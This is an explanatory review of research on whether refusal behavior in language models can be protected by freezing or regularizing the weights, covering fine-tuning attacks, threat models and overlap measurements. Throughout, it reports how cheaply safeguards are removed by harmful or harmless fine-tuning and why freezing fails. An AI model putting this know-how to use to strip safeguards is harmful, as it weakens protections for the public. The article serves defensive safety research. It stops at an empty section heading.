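# Safety–Utility Entanglement and the Limits of Protecting Refusal in Model Weights

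## What does it mean to protect refusal in the weights, and against whom?

Safety–utility entanglement means that a language model's refusal behavior (its trained tendency to decline harmful requests) and its utility (its usefulness on ordinary tasks) depend on the same weights, the model's internal numbers. Developers train chat models to refuse requests such as help with a weapon, but anyone who can train the model further can undo this, sometimes without meaning to. Some researchers have proposed finding the weights that refusal depends on and protecting them. If much of the model's utility depends on the same weights, keeping them fixed may prevent the model from learning the task for which someone wanted to retrain it.

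### Weights, fine-tuning and refusal

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that function. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta that appears in many of the experiments below, has about eight billion of them. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time, so that the word that actually came next becomes likelier. Fine-tuning is more training of the same kind on a much smaller set of examples, chosen for a purpose. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for a change Δθ to the current weights θ:

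minimize over Δθ: Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here uᵢ is the user's message in example i, sᵢ is the standing instruction that precedes it, and aᵢ is the answer the trainer wants. The term p is the probability that the changed model gives that answer, and training pushes it toward 1. Nothing in the expression refers to refusal, so training makes changes that raise this probability even if they also weaken refusal.

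Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer numbers. Models keep most of their weights in large matrices, and LoRA leaves such a matrix W fixed and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights, while a correction of rank 32 (B has 32 columns, A has 32 rows) has about 262,000 numbers to train, less than 2% as many. Because the model's behavior depends on the sum, LoRA can change that behavior thoroughly without changing any of the original weights.

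Refusal also comes from fine-tuning. In *Antibody* (2026), a defense for companies that sell fine-tuning, the provider trains the model on harmful prompts paired with refusals. Many developers add preference training, which raises the probability of whichever of two answers a rater preferred. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues made an especially strict version of Llama-3.1-8B with about 10,000 harmful prompts and refusals written by GPT-4o. Its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model does not refuse, fell to 0%. The paper measured this as the share of answers that an AI judge marked unsafe.

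Training that breaks refusal does not seem to erase the model's knowledge of which requests are harmful. After 100 harmless examples had broken refusal in these models, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%, which is hard to explain if the models had to relearn that knowledge from scratch. Guo and colleagues conclude that safety training mostly routes harmful requests to a refusal, and that later training disrupts this routing.

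### Freezing, regularizing and isolating

Weight-level protection is any defense that works by constraining or shaping the model's own weights. It takes three main forms.

Freezing keeps chosen weights fixed during further training. A provider might score every weight by its importance for refusal and have the training program skip the top few percent (the safety-critical weights) at each update. The more these overlap with the weights that the new task needs, the more of the task's weights are frozen too.

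Regularization lets the weights change but penalizes some changes. The simplest version adds λ‖Δθ‖² to the expression above. This penalty grows as the weights move farther from those of the safe model, and λ sets its strength. The penalty can also apply to gradients, to the model's internal states or to its answers. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) defends models that write code with a fine-tuning objective that preserves the safe model's preferences among responses and reinforces refusal.

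Isolating a behavior or a body of knowledge means confining it to an identifiable set of weights or directions. A direction is a fixed pattern of change across many weights. For example, a developer could arrange pretraining so that text about dangerous viruses updates only one reserved block of weights, and then delete that block.

### Four people who might retrain a model

How hard refusal is to protect depends on who is doing the retraining and what they want.

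The first case is a customer who fine-tunes on harmless data and weakens refusal by accident. When Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, its attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, so a customer who ran any tests would probably notice the damage. With LoRA, the same 100 examples produced an attack success rate of only 2.4%. But with 5,000 examples the rate reached 44.8%, while MMLU fell only to 65.3% and the score on a reading test improved slightly. This customer would have a model that passes the usual checks but answers nearly half of the harmful test requests. They are still the easiest person to protect, because they would gladly accept any help in keeping refusal.

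A customer whose data include a few harmful examples is a harder case. The customer may have added them deliberately or picked them up by scraping a forum, and *Antibody* allows for both. In a test in *RefusalGuard* (2026), ten synthetic harmful examples were enough to weaken refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and shift the internal directions associated with it, under both LoRA and another lightweight method. Ordinary quality checks are little use here either, because intact accuracy on the stated task hides the loss of safety. The attacker imagined in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) relies on this.

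Another attacker is the motivated customer of a hosted fine-tuning service. In hosted fine-tuning, as *Surgery* (2026) describes it, the customer uploads a dataset, the provider trains the model and keeps it on its own machines, and the customer sends it requests. A motivated customer can adapt the data to the provider's defense but can change little else. On the service that Qi and colleagues used, the only training setting customers could change was the number of passes over the data. Providers can catch openly harmful data, but according to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), determined customers have got past several layers of checks at once.

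The hardest person to stop is a motivated one who holds a model's open weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download, modify and fine-tune. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that someone with the weights can trivially switch off any filter that came with the model, and that the developer has no reliable way to stop the use of copies already in circulation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. But once one skilled person removes the safeguards and publishes the result, others need only download it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have already fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

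### Who runs the training

Freezing safety-critical weights means instructing the training program not to update them. The file a developer publishes contains the weights' values but cannot enforce that instruction, so freezing protects the weights only when the defender runs the training. Anyone who downloads the file can use their own training program and update those weights. They can also remove a regularization penalty, because whoever runs the training chooses the objective.

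A well-meaning holder of the weights may keep both freezing and regularizing in place, since they want what the developer wants. Both can therefore help anyone who might erode refusal by accident, whether they use open weights or a hosted service. The provider of a hosted service can also impose them on all its customers, even unwilling ones, though how well they work there has to be tested. A provider can also add its own safety examples to a customer's data. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safety examples, 23.0% of test requests drew the worst harmfulness rating, compared with 91.8% without the safety examples and 1.8% for the original model. None of these measures works against a motivated holder of open weights.

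Once the weights are public, only the protections that the developer built into them before release can matter. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a safeguard added after pretraining must survive adversarial fine-tuning to hold after such a release. Isolating can meet this condition if the developer deletes the isolated block of weights before releasing the file, though someone who has the file may still try to train the knowledge back in. The other route is to harden the weights so that they resist retraining. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) explains that any such hardening is at a disadvantage because the defender acts once, and the attacker then controls every later update, including how long to keep training. In all 72 of the paper's runs against models with such defenses, the model ended more harmful than it was at release.

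### Safety regime and security regime

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, give names to the two situations that a developer of open weights may have in mind. In the "safety regime" there is no adversary. Extra resistance to retraining is worth having because it makes accidental loss of refusal less likely, and because it helps a developer act responsibly and avoid liability. In the "security regime" there are motivated attackers, with varying skill and budgets. (They leave out attackers who could afford to train a model from scratch or to copy one by distillation, that is, by training a new model on the old one's outputs.)

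Their own defense alters the weights before release so that ordinary fine-tuning breaks down, and it works well in the safety regime. But they prove that an attacker who understands the defense can restore fast training with a linear increase in the model's size. They think even a defense that required a substantial training budget to break would deter only attackers with little skill or money. A good result in the safety regime is therefore weak evidence about the security regime, and many disagreements over whether a defense "works" arise because people have different regimes in mind.

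The accidental eroder belongs to the safety regime, and the motivated customer and the motivated holder belong to the security regime. Rosati and colleagues drew this distinction for open weights, but it also applies fairly well to hosted services. The customer with a few harmful examples could belong to either regime, depending on whether the examples were included deliberately, and the provider may be unable to tell from the dataset.

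*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), an earlier paper from Rosati's group, defines a successful defense in terms of the attacker's training budget. The defender picks a threshold φ, the most harmfulness it will accept. A model has strong resistance if its harmfulness never exceeds φ, however many training steps the attacker takes, and weak resistance if exceeding φ takes more steps than the attacker's budget allows. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, open-weight models can have at most weak resistance.

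Resistance is only one of the conditions. The defended model should also perform about as well as before on harmless tasks (stability), the defense should hold against harmful data the defender never saw (generalization), and harmless fine-tuning should still work at about the usual speed (trainability). Trainability is optional in this scheme, since a model that nobody can retrain is still protected, but without it people with innocent purposes would have a reason to remove the defense. Entanglement particularly threatens stability and trainability, because if refusal and utility depend on the same weights, a defender who freezes or reshapes those weights to gain resistance may lose one of the two.

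### The early evidence that refusal is cheap to remove

The price was very low at the outset. In October 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, had undone most of the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading commercial model. They put 330 harmful instructions to it and had GPT-4 rate each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The share of answers rated 5 went from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model, ten examples took it from 0.3% to 50.0%, and fifty took it to 80.3%. Developers had spent thousands or millions of examples on safety training, and Qi and colleagues inferred that such training makes relatively superficial changes to a model. Harmless data did less damage: one pass over Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's figure from 5.5% to 31.8%. (The starting points differ because the standing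 instructions did.)

Model size was not much of an obstacle either. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work from the same period in which Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to undo the safety training of the much larger Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

The commercial half of this evidence is now historical. OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on October 23, 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. It also closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organizations on May 7, 2026, and its remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. But when OpenAI announced the change, the software company Tessl noted that business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud services.

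Nobody can retire an open-weight model in this way, and removing the safeguards from newer ones is still cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 UK AI Security Institute finding that safeguards can be removed in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that removing them from Kimi K2.5, a recent Chinese open-weight model, took $500 of fine-tuning, and attributes the figure to an April 2026 paper by Yong and colleagues.

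## How much do the weights for safety and usefulness overlap?

A model has to understand a request before it can judge the request harmful. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, give the example of a user who asks for five key steps to commit a fraud. The model must understand that the user wants a list of steps, recognize that fraud is illegal and harmful, and write a refusal. It does much of the same reading and writing when someone asks for five steps to bake bread, so the weights for refusal and utility almost certainly overlap somewhat. Researchers have had to measure how large the overlap is, and whether enough of refusal lies outside it for a defender to protect separately.

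A model has to understand a request to refuse it, but it doesn't need to be able to refuse in order to do arithmetic. A pretrained model can do many ordinary tasks before anyone trains it to refuse.

### Scoring individual weights

Wei and colleagues looked for refusal weight by weight in two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion weights. (Researchers still build on their method, as in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026).) They used two sets of examples: harmful instructions with the model's own refusals, and ordinary instructions with helpful answers, from which they had filtered out anything related to safety. On each set they gave every weight w an importance score. One of their scores, called SNIP, is

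I(w) = average over the examples of |w · ∂L/∂w|

Here L is the loss, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the example's answer, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. The product of w and ∂L/∂w estimates how much the loss would change if w became zero. If a weight has a high score on the refusal examples, the model's refusals are sensitive to it. A second score, Wanda, estimates a weight's effect on the output of its own layer by multiplying the size of the weight by the size of the signals that reach it.

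To measure overlap, they took the top 5% of weights for refusal (S) and the top 5% for utility (U) and computed the Jaccard index:

J(S, U) = |S ∩ U| / |S ∪ U|

The index is 0 if the two sets have no weights in common and 1 if they are identical. It was higher in the attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, than in the MLP layers, which process each word's internal state separately. Comparing the main directions in each weight matrix, rather than its individual weights, gave the same pattern.

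Another of their results gives a rough figure for the whole 7B model. Removing U from S left 2.41% of the model's weights, so the other 2.59%, slightly more than half of the top refusal weights, also ranked among the top utility weights. The Jaccard index is therefore about 0.35, compared with about 0.03 for two random sets of this size.

Wei and colleagues then set weights to zero to see what the model lost. Without the weights that scored highest for refusal, the 7B model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would give roughly 0.37, so the model had lost nearly all the ability these tests measure. The loss of refusal is also less informative than it sounds, because they counted an attack as successful whenever the answer lacked the usual phrases of refusal, so gibberish would count as a success too.

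When they instead spared the weights that also mattered for utility and removed only the remaining refusal weights, less than 3% of the model, the attack success rate rose from 0 to as much as 92%, while accuracy stayed above 0.5. This is the main evidence that refusal is sparse and separable.

However, the separation was not very clean at this level. In the case with 92% attack success, accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.51, about a third of the way to guessing. Separating by direction worked better. Removing a handful of directions that utility did not rely on broke about 70% of refusals and left accuracy at 0.58. So there is a part of refusal that these six tests barely depend on.

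Wei and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless instructions using the output of a single attention head, one of the 1,024 small units that make up the 7B model's attention layers. The classifiers were more than 95% accurate for about half of the heads, and 78% accurate for the worst. But for the same loss in the model's accuracy, removing the heads with the best classifiers broke refusal less effectively than removing the weights that mattered for refusal but not for utility. Information about whether a request is harmful is present almost everywhere in the model, and finding it in a component does not show that refusal depends on that component. This makes it hard to identify the weights responsible for refusal.

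### Do different datasets pick out the same weights?

If refusal occupies a definite part of a model, researchers should find roughly the same part whichever harmful requests they use to look for it. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) call this property convergent identifiability in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* They also expect that changing a "safety region" should change safety but leave other abilities alone. Earlier researchers had checked those two properties to some extent, but none had checked whether different datasets lead to the same region.

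They tested four methods, which look for refusal in individual weights (SNIP and Wanda, counted as one method), in whole rows or columns of weight matrices (SafeNeuron), in consecutive layers (SafeLayer), and in the weights of a LoRA correction (NLSR). For each method they assembled ten datasets of harmful requests. One was the dataset from the method's original paper, and they sampled nine of the same size from a public collection. They then computed the intersection over union, which extends the Jaccard index to more than two sets:

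IoU = (components in all ten regions) / (components in at least one region)

They repeated the calculation after subtracting from each region the components that the same method had marked as important for utility.

| Method | IoU of the ten safety regions | IoU after subtracting utility components |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |

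Li and colleagues describe the overlap as low to moderate and conclude that current methods do not find a stable, dataset-independent region. That is fair, but their measure is strict, because a component must appear in all ten regions to count. Ten random selections of 1% of a model's weights would have almost nothing in common, whereas SNIP's top 1% in Llama-2-7B-Chat had an IoU of 0.29. There does seem to be a stable core, along with many weights that are identified only with some datasets.

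The drop between the two columns is evidence that safety and utility weights overlap, although the figures themselves compare safety regions only with one another. Subtracting utility components shrinks both the intersection and the union of the safety regions, so IoU can fall only if utility components make up a larger share of the intersection than of the union. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, SafeNeuron's IoU fell from 0.62 to 0.16. This requires the intersection to shrink by 74% if the union stays the same, and by more if the union shrinks too. At least about three quarters of the components selected with all ten datasets must therefore have been important for utility as well. By this measure, the components that different harmful requests have in common are mostly used for handling requests in general, while those specific to refusal vary more with the requests.

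The choice of data can also make a region look more stable than it is. Li and colleagues applied SafeNeuron to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that the IoU (with utility components subtracted) fell as they added datasets one at a time. The last addition lowered it by only 3.3% when that dataset was one of the nine sampled ones, which looks like convergence, but by 23.7% when it was the original paper's dataset. The nine samples were nearly identical in meaning, and the original differed slightly. In a further test, each dataset covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, datasets that were more similar in meaning had regions that overlapped more (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77), though the link was weak for SafeNeuron.

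The LoRA method gave an IoU of 0.39 for Llama-3-8B and 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.01 for Mistral-7B. After the subtraction, these fell to 0.08, 0.09 and 0.001. These results may be weaker evidence about refusal than the others, because many different pairs of thin matrices B and A have the same product. Two LoRA corrections could therefore have identical effects even if their individual numbers are very different. This is a simple case of parameter redundancy, in which many weight settings produce the same behavior.

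Li and colleagues could not reproduce the layer-level method, SafeLayer, in full. They confirmed its starting point, that the internal states for harmful and harmless requests begin to diverge in the middle layers, in four models and with all ten datasets. But they could not replicate the next step, which finds the exact boundaries of the "safety layers" by making a range of layers stronger or weaker and counting how many harmless but alarming-sounding questions the model refuses. Their counts did not match the original paper's, and three sets of questions gave different boundaries. For Llama 3, the peaks that should have marked the upper boundary came at layers 13, 16 and 28.

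These results don't rule out a safety region that better methods could find. Li and colleagues say they are diagnosing how consistent the methods are, not refuting their usefulness. They tested only models of up to 13 billion weights, far smaller than the leading open-weight models, and used mostly English data.

### The same neurons, used differently

Two behaviors can rely on the same components but use them differently. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied neurons, meaning the individual numbers that an MLP layer computes as the model reads and writes. The study compared Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, each with about 7 billion weights, before and after safety training. In each model, it picked out the 20,000 neurons whose activity had changed most, which were 3% to 6% of the total. Copying only these neurons' activity from the safety-trained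 model into the version from before that training, word by word as it wrote, recovered over 90% of the trained model's safety.

They then repeated the search for other kinds of training. The neurons that changed with training for helpfulness were largely the same as the safety neurons, with about 15,000 appearing in both sets. Neurons for reasoning and for extracting information from text overlapped much less with the safety neurons.

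Chen and colleagues copied the activity of the shared neurons between the two trained models. When the safety-trained Llama 2 received the helpfulness-trained model's activity, its answers became more helpful and less safe. The opposite transfer made answers safer and less helpful. The results were the same for Mistral and Gemma. Safety and helpfulness therefore need different levels of activity in the same neurons, which a list of important components can't show.

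Chen and colleagues' method also found nearly the same neurons across five training runs with different random seeds, with the sets overlapping by more than 95%. This need not contradict Li and colleagues' finding that the regions moved when the data changed, because Chen and colleagues kept the data the same. Their training method also rescales neurons' activity without altering the underlying weights, so their findings may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning.

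### Directions of change

Fine-tuning moves millions of weights together, so defenders might do better to look for directions of change than individual weights. Some defenders assume that safety depends on a small set of directions and that they can prevent fine-tuning from changing the weights along them. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B.

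They began with the alignment update, the difference between the weights of an aligned model and those of the pretrained model it came from. If any directions carry safety, this difference ought to contain them. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the update to each weight matrix into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the total change each accounts for. Let the columns of a matrix U be the top k directions. Then

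P = UUᵀ

is a projection. Multiplying a later update Δ by P keeps the part of Δ that lies along those directions, and multiplying by I − P keeps everything else. The energy-kept ratio is the share of the update that survives:

energy kept = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

In two dimensions, if Δ is the arrow (3, 4) and the only top direction is horizontal, PΔ is (3, 0) and the ratio is 9/25, or 0.36.

Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 math word problems to get a useful update and, separately, on 4,000 unsafe answers to get a harmful one. They measured utility as accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math. For the harmful score, they had GPT-4o-mini rate the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5 and took the average.

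The energy that updates kept in the top k alignment directions rose linearly with k, in the same way for harmful and useful updates, and it rose just as fast with randomly chosen directions. If the top alignment directions were special to safety, harmful updates should have had more of their energy there than useful ones.

Yet the part of an update along the top alignment directions affected behavior more than the part along a random selection of them. In Llama 3.2 1B, the full useful update raised accuracy from 0.13 to 0.36. Keeping only the part along the top quarter of the directions gave 0.21, and keeping the part along a random quarter gave 0.16. The full harmful update raised the harmful score from 2.80 to 4.07, compared with 3.29 for the top quarter and 3.11 for a random quarter. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions are simply those in which changing the weights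 strongly affects behavior, whatever the purpose of the change.

They write that the top directions amplify helpful and harmful behavior equally, but that claim is too strong for at least one model. In Llama 2 7B, the top quarter produced a harmful score of 2.34, compared with 1.91 for the random quarter, while accuracy differed by only one percentage point (0.24 and 0.23). That model's alignment directions therefore seem to have some special connection with safety.

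#### Removing the directions

Next they tested a case closer to what a fine-tuning provider might face, a dataset of math problems with 20% harmful examples mixed in. They trained on the mixture, then removed the part of the update that lay along the top alignment directions, to see whether this would remove the harmful behavior but preserve the math ability. As they removed more directions, harmfulness and math accuracy fell together. Removing the top directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate, so targeting the alignment directions worked worse than choosing directions at random.

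In the smaller Qwen models, accuracy on MMLU hardly changed under any projection, so a general loss of capability is unlikely to explain the pattern. These models refused only about 3% to 6% of harmless requests, so they had not become safer by refusing everything. The pattern also held when Ponkshe and colleagues applied the projection to one layer at a time, in ten layers of the smallest Qwen model.

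#### Comparing the updates with each other

The alignment update might simply be the wrong place to look, so they also compared the updates directly. They took the main directions of two updates, enough to account for a chosen share of each update's energy, and made them the columns of matrices Q₁ and Q₂, with k₁ and k₂ columns. The mode subspace overlap is

MSO = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap measure is 0 when the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 when the smaller set lies wholly inside the larger. Alignment and harmful training push refusal in opposite ways, but the measure ignores the sign of a direction, so if safety had a distinct subspace, those two updates should have overlapped strongly. All pairs overlapped more than random directions would, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the pair that overlapped most in any layer of any model. In the main comparison,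 the useful and harmful updates overlapped most.

Part of that result may come from how the updates arose. The useful and harmful updates both started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, while the alignment update came from the developer's own, much larger training run. Ponkshe and colleagues did repeat the work on models that they had safety-tuned themselves. There the useful and safety updates overlapped most, which also counts against a separate safety subspace. But these models were not very safe. The safety-tuned Llama 2 7B had a harmful score of 3.54, not far below the pretrained model's 4.27, while Meta's aligned version scored 1.74. An update that taught so little refusal is a weak guide to where refusal lies. (A Llama 3.2 1B model that they safety-tuned with preference training gave the same results.)

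Finally, they applied the same measure to the models' internal states. They ran 5,000 math problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the models and compared the main directions of the resulting states. The states from the two harmful sets were not always more similar to each other than to the states from the math problems.

#### What a linear test can miss

Ponkshe and colleagues regard this last finding as compatible with a well-known line of work in which researchers find a single direction in a model's internal states that switches refusal on or off. A direction can control refusal in one fixed model without being specific to safety or keeping its role after further training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) traces refusal's frequent dependence on a few directions partly to the training data, where refusals tend to start with the same few words. If so, some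 of refusal's apparent simplicity comes from the examples developers chose and could change with different ones.

Ponkshe and colleagues' tests all look for linear structure, meaning flat sets of directions, so they would miss a safety mechanism with a more complicated shape. They measured utility mainly with a single math test. Wei and colleagues used six tests, all multiple-choice, and Li and colleagues identified utility weights from a single dataset of everyday instructions. Refusal might overlap more, or less, with what a model needs to write software or hold a long conversation.

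### Three meanings of entanglement

"Sparse and separable" and "entangled" can both describe the same model, because refusal and utility can depend on each other in at least three ways.

Safety and usefulness share a location when the same weights are important for both. In Wei and colleagues' 7B model, about half of the top-scoring refusal weights are also important for usefulness, so the overlap is well above chance but far from complete. It also varies across the model. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) ranks attention heads by how strongly the two goals conflict in them and argues that the conflict is local.

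Shared sensitivity to training means that changing the weights to improve safety or usefulness also tends to change the other. Ponkshe and colleagues' results are mainly about this kind of overlap. Their measure ignores sign, so it cannot show whether a change along a shared direction that improves one would improve or harm the other. *NeuronGuard* (2026) partly answers this question, reporting that in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps, the change that would most improve the customer's task pointed partly against the change that would most improve safety.

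Sensitivity can also develop during training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that even when fine-tuning starts out perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety, the curvature of the loss can gradually bend its path into them. Under the paper's assumptions, the damage to safety grows with the fourth power of training time, so training twice as long does sixteen times the damage. If this is right, fine-tuning that looks harmless at first may damage safety later.

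Functional dependence means that one behavior cannot work without the other. Here the dependence is lopsided. A model must understand requests to refuse the right ones, which is why removing all the top refusal weights ruined its usefulness as well as its refusals. But a model can lose much of its refusal and remain useful, as happened when Wei and colleagues removed only the refusal weights that utility did not share.

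These three do not have to occur together. Chen and colleagues' helpfulness and safety neurons share a location but need opposite settings. A weight that isn't needed for utility may still change when someone trains the model on a new task, because training adjusts any weight that helps with that task.

The method in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) matched the safety of a training process that uses far more resources. It trained only 0.24% as many parameters as the model has weights, and the model lost little on four ability tests. This shows that safety training need not reduce utility much. It does not show that refusal is confined to 0.24% of the weights, because a low-rank update can change every weight in the matrices it applies to. It also does not show that later training would leave refusal intact.

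Measured overlap can still help predict side effects. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) studied a different pair, safety and a model's tendency to answer in the right language. It compared the two sets of features (directions in the model's internal states) layer by layer, then strengthened or weakened the safety features. This disturbed the language of the answers more when the two sets were closer. In a layer of a Llama model where they barely overlapped, strengthening features associated with harmlessness cut harmful responses by 12 percentage points with almost no effect on language. Developers may therefore be able to avoid some side effects by choosing where to intervene.

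To remove refusal without losing utility, someone only needs to find something that refusal depends on and utility does not, and Wei and colleagues found this. Protecting refusal during fine-tuning requires more, because the model must also be able to learn the new task without disturbing refusal, either by changing the protected weights or by changing other weights in ways that bypass them. Ponkshe and colleagues' results suggest that this is difficult, and Wei and colleagues found that freezing the top-scoring weights did little to stop fine-tuning from breaking refusal.

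## Does freezing the safety-critical weights preserve refusal?

Freezing is easy to implement. At each step of training, the program works out how the loss L changes with each weight w and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. To freeze a weight, the provider multiplies its update by zero:

w ← w − η · m · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size, and m is 0 for a frozen weight and 1 for a free one. A frozen weight keeps the exact value it had in the safe model. Whether the model still refuses after training depends on how the free weights have changed.

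### Freezing two thirds of a model

Wei and colleagues ranked the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat by importance for refusal, froze a share of them starting with the most important, and fine-tuned the rest on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca. They tested each model on 100 harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 0. The table shows how many of the 100 requests each fine-tuned model did not refuse.

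| Training examples | None frozen | 9.6% frozen | 19.2% frozen | 28.8% frozen | 48.1% frozen | 67.3% frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53 | 52 | 40 | 38 | 34 | 23 |
| 50 | 91 | 92 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 85 |
| 100 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 89 |

Freezing two thirds of the weights helps preserve refusal after training on ten examples. The model complies with 23 of the 100 requests instead of 53, a difference far too large to be chance. After 100 examples, the same freeze reduces compliance by five requests, which could easily be chance in a test of this size. Freezing only the top tenth of the weights has almost no effect at any length of training, although that tenth should contain the weights that matter most for refusal.

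These examples were harmless and very few. A real customer might bring thousands, so even one who erodes refusal by accident would soon train past the point where this kind of freezing helps. Wei and colleagues did not report how well the partly frozen models learned from Alpaca, so the table does not show how much freezing hinders learning. The table may also somewhat overstate the loss of refusal, because this test, too, counts gibberish as compliance.

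The freeze was less thorough than it looks from the percentages. Wei and colleagues' method scores only the large matrices inside the model's layers, and it ranks weights within each row of a matrix. Each row's weights are used to compute one weighted sum of at least 4,096 inputs. The last column of the table appears to represent freezing the top 70% of every row, which leaves over 1,200 free weights in each sum. In total, about 2.2 billion weights remain free.

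LoRA freezes every original weight but can still break refusal, because the model computes with the sum of those weights and a trained correction. To freeze particular weights in a LoRA run, a provider therefore has to stop the correction from changing those entries in the sum.

### A toy model of refusal

A small example shows how training can defeat a freeze. Suppose a model refuses whenever a certain score is above 1, and the score is a sum of 101 weights:

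score = a + w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀₀

The weight a is 2.0, and the other hundred start at 0. The score is 2.0, so the model refuses.

Any sensible method would identify *a* as the safety-critical weight, so the defender freezes it. Setting *a* to zero ends refusal, but the hundred small weights are already 0, so setting any of them to zero changes nothing. For the same reason, SNIP, the importance score that multiplies each weight by its gradient, gives each of them a score of exactly 0.

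Fine-tuning then moves each of the hundred free weights by −0.011. Together they lower the score by 1.1, to 0.9, and the model stops refusing, although a is still 2.0. The total distance moved, measured in the usual way as the square root of the sum of the squares (the L2 norm), is

√(100 × 0.011²) = 0.11

Moving *a* alone would have required a distance of at least 1. Freezing *a* prevents that change but still allows a shorter one with the same result. Because the distance is small, penalizing it would have little effect.

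Importance scores of this kind measure how much refusal relies on a weight's current value, not how the weight could affect the model after further training. A weight that contributes nothing now can contribute a great deal after a small change.

Partial freezing has much the same effect in the toy model as in Wei and colleagues' table. Suppose each training step lowers every free weight by 0.001. With all hundred free, the score reaches 0.9 after 11 steps. If the defender also freezes 67 of the hundred, reaching 0.9 takes 34 steps. The freeze about triples the training needed, so it keeps the score from reaching 0.9 if training stops after 20 steps but not if it runs to 200.

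The hundred weights must also move in the same direction. If each one moved by 0.011 up or down at random, the distance would still be 0.11, but the changes would mostly cancel. The score would typically shift by only about 0.11 from 2.0, which is too little to endanger refusal. The damage therefore depends heavily on whether the training data push the free weights the same way. Harmless data sometimes do. Alpaca, for example, consists of instructions followed by answers, so training on it rewards compliance and never refusal. Someone who wants to remove refusal chooses data that push the weights this way.

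The defender can fully protect refusal by freezing all hundred weights as well. But if a new task needs to change some of those weights, the model can no longer learn it. Suppose the customer's task requires the first ten weights to fall by 0.2 each. If they are free to change, the score drops by 2.0 and refusal is gone, unless the other ninety rise to compensate. Freezing them prevents that drop, but then the customer has paid for training that teaches the model nothing. If the task used only weights that don't affect the score, the defender could freeze all 101 without interfering with it.

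Parameter redundancy, meaning here that many combinations of weights can produce the same sum, increases the number of weights a defender must freeze. Entanglement, the overlap between those weights and the ones the customer's task uses, increases how much freezing them impairs training on that task. Either problem alone would probably be manageable. If refusal had only one route through the model, freezing it would do little harm to the task even if the route included a few useful weights. With both problems, the defender has to freeze many of the weights the customer wants to train.

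Refusal in a real model is more complicated than the toy score's single sum and threshold, because the layers are nonlinear and weights in different layers multiply one another's effects. But each layer is made up of sums with the same form as the toy score, and in Wei and colleagues' experiment every one of those sums had hundreds of free terms.

### Do other weights take over?

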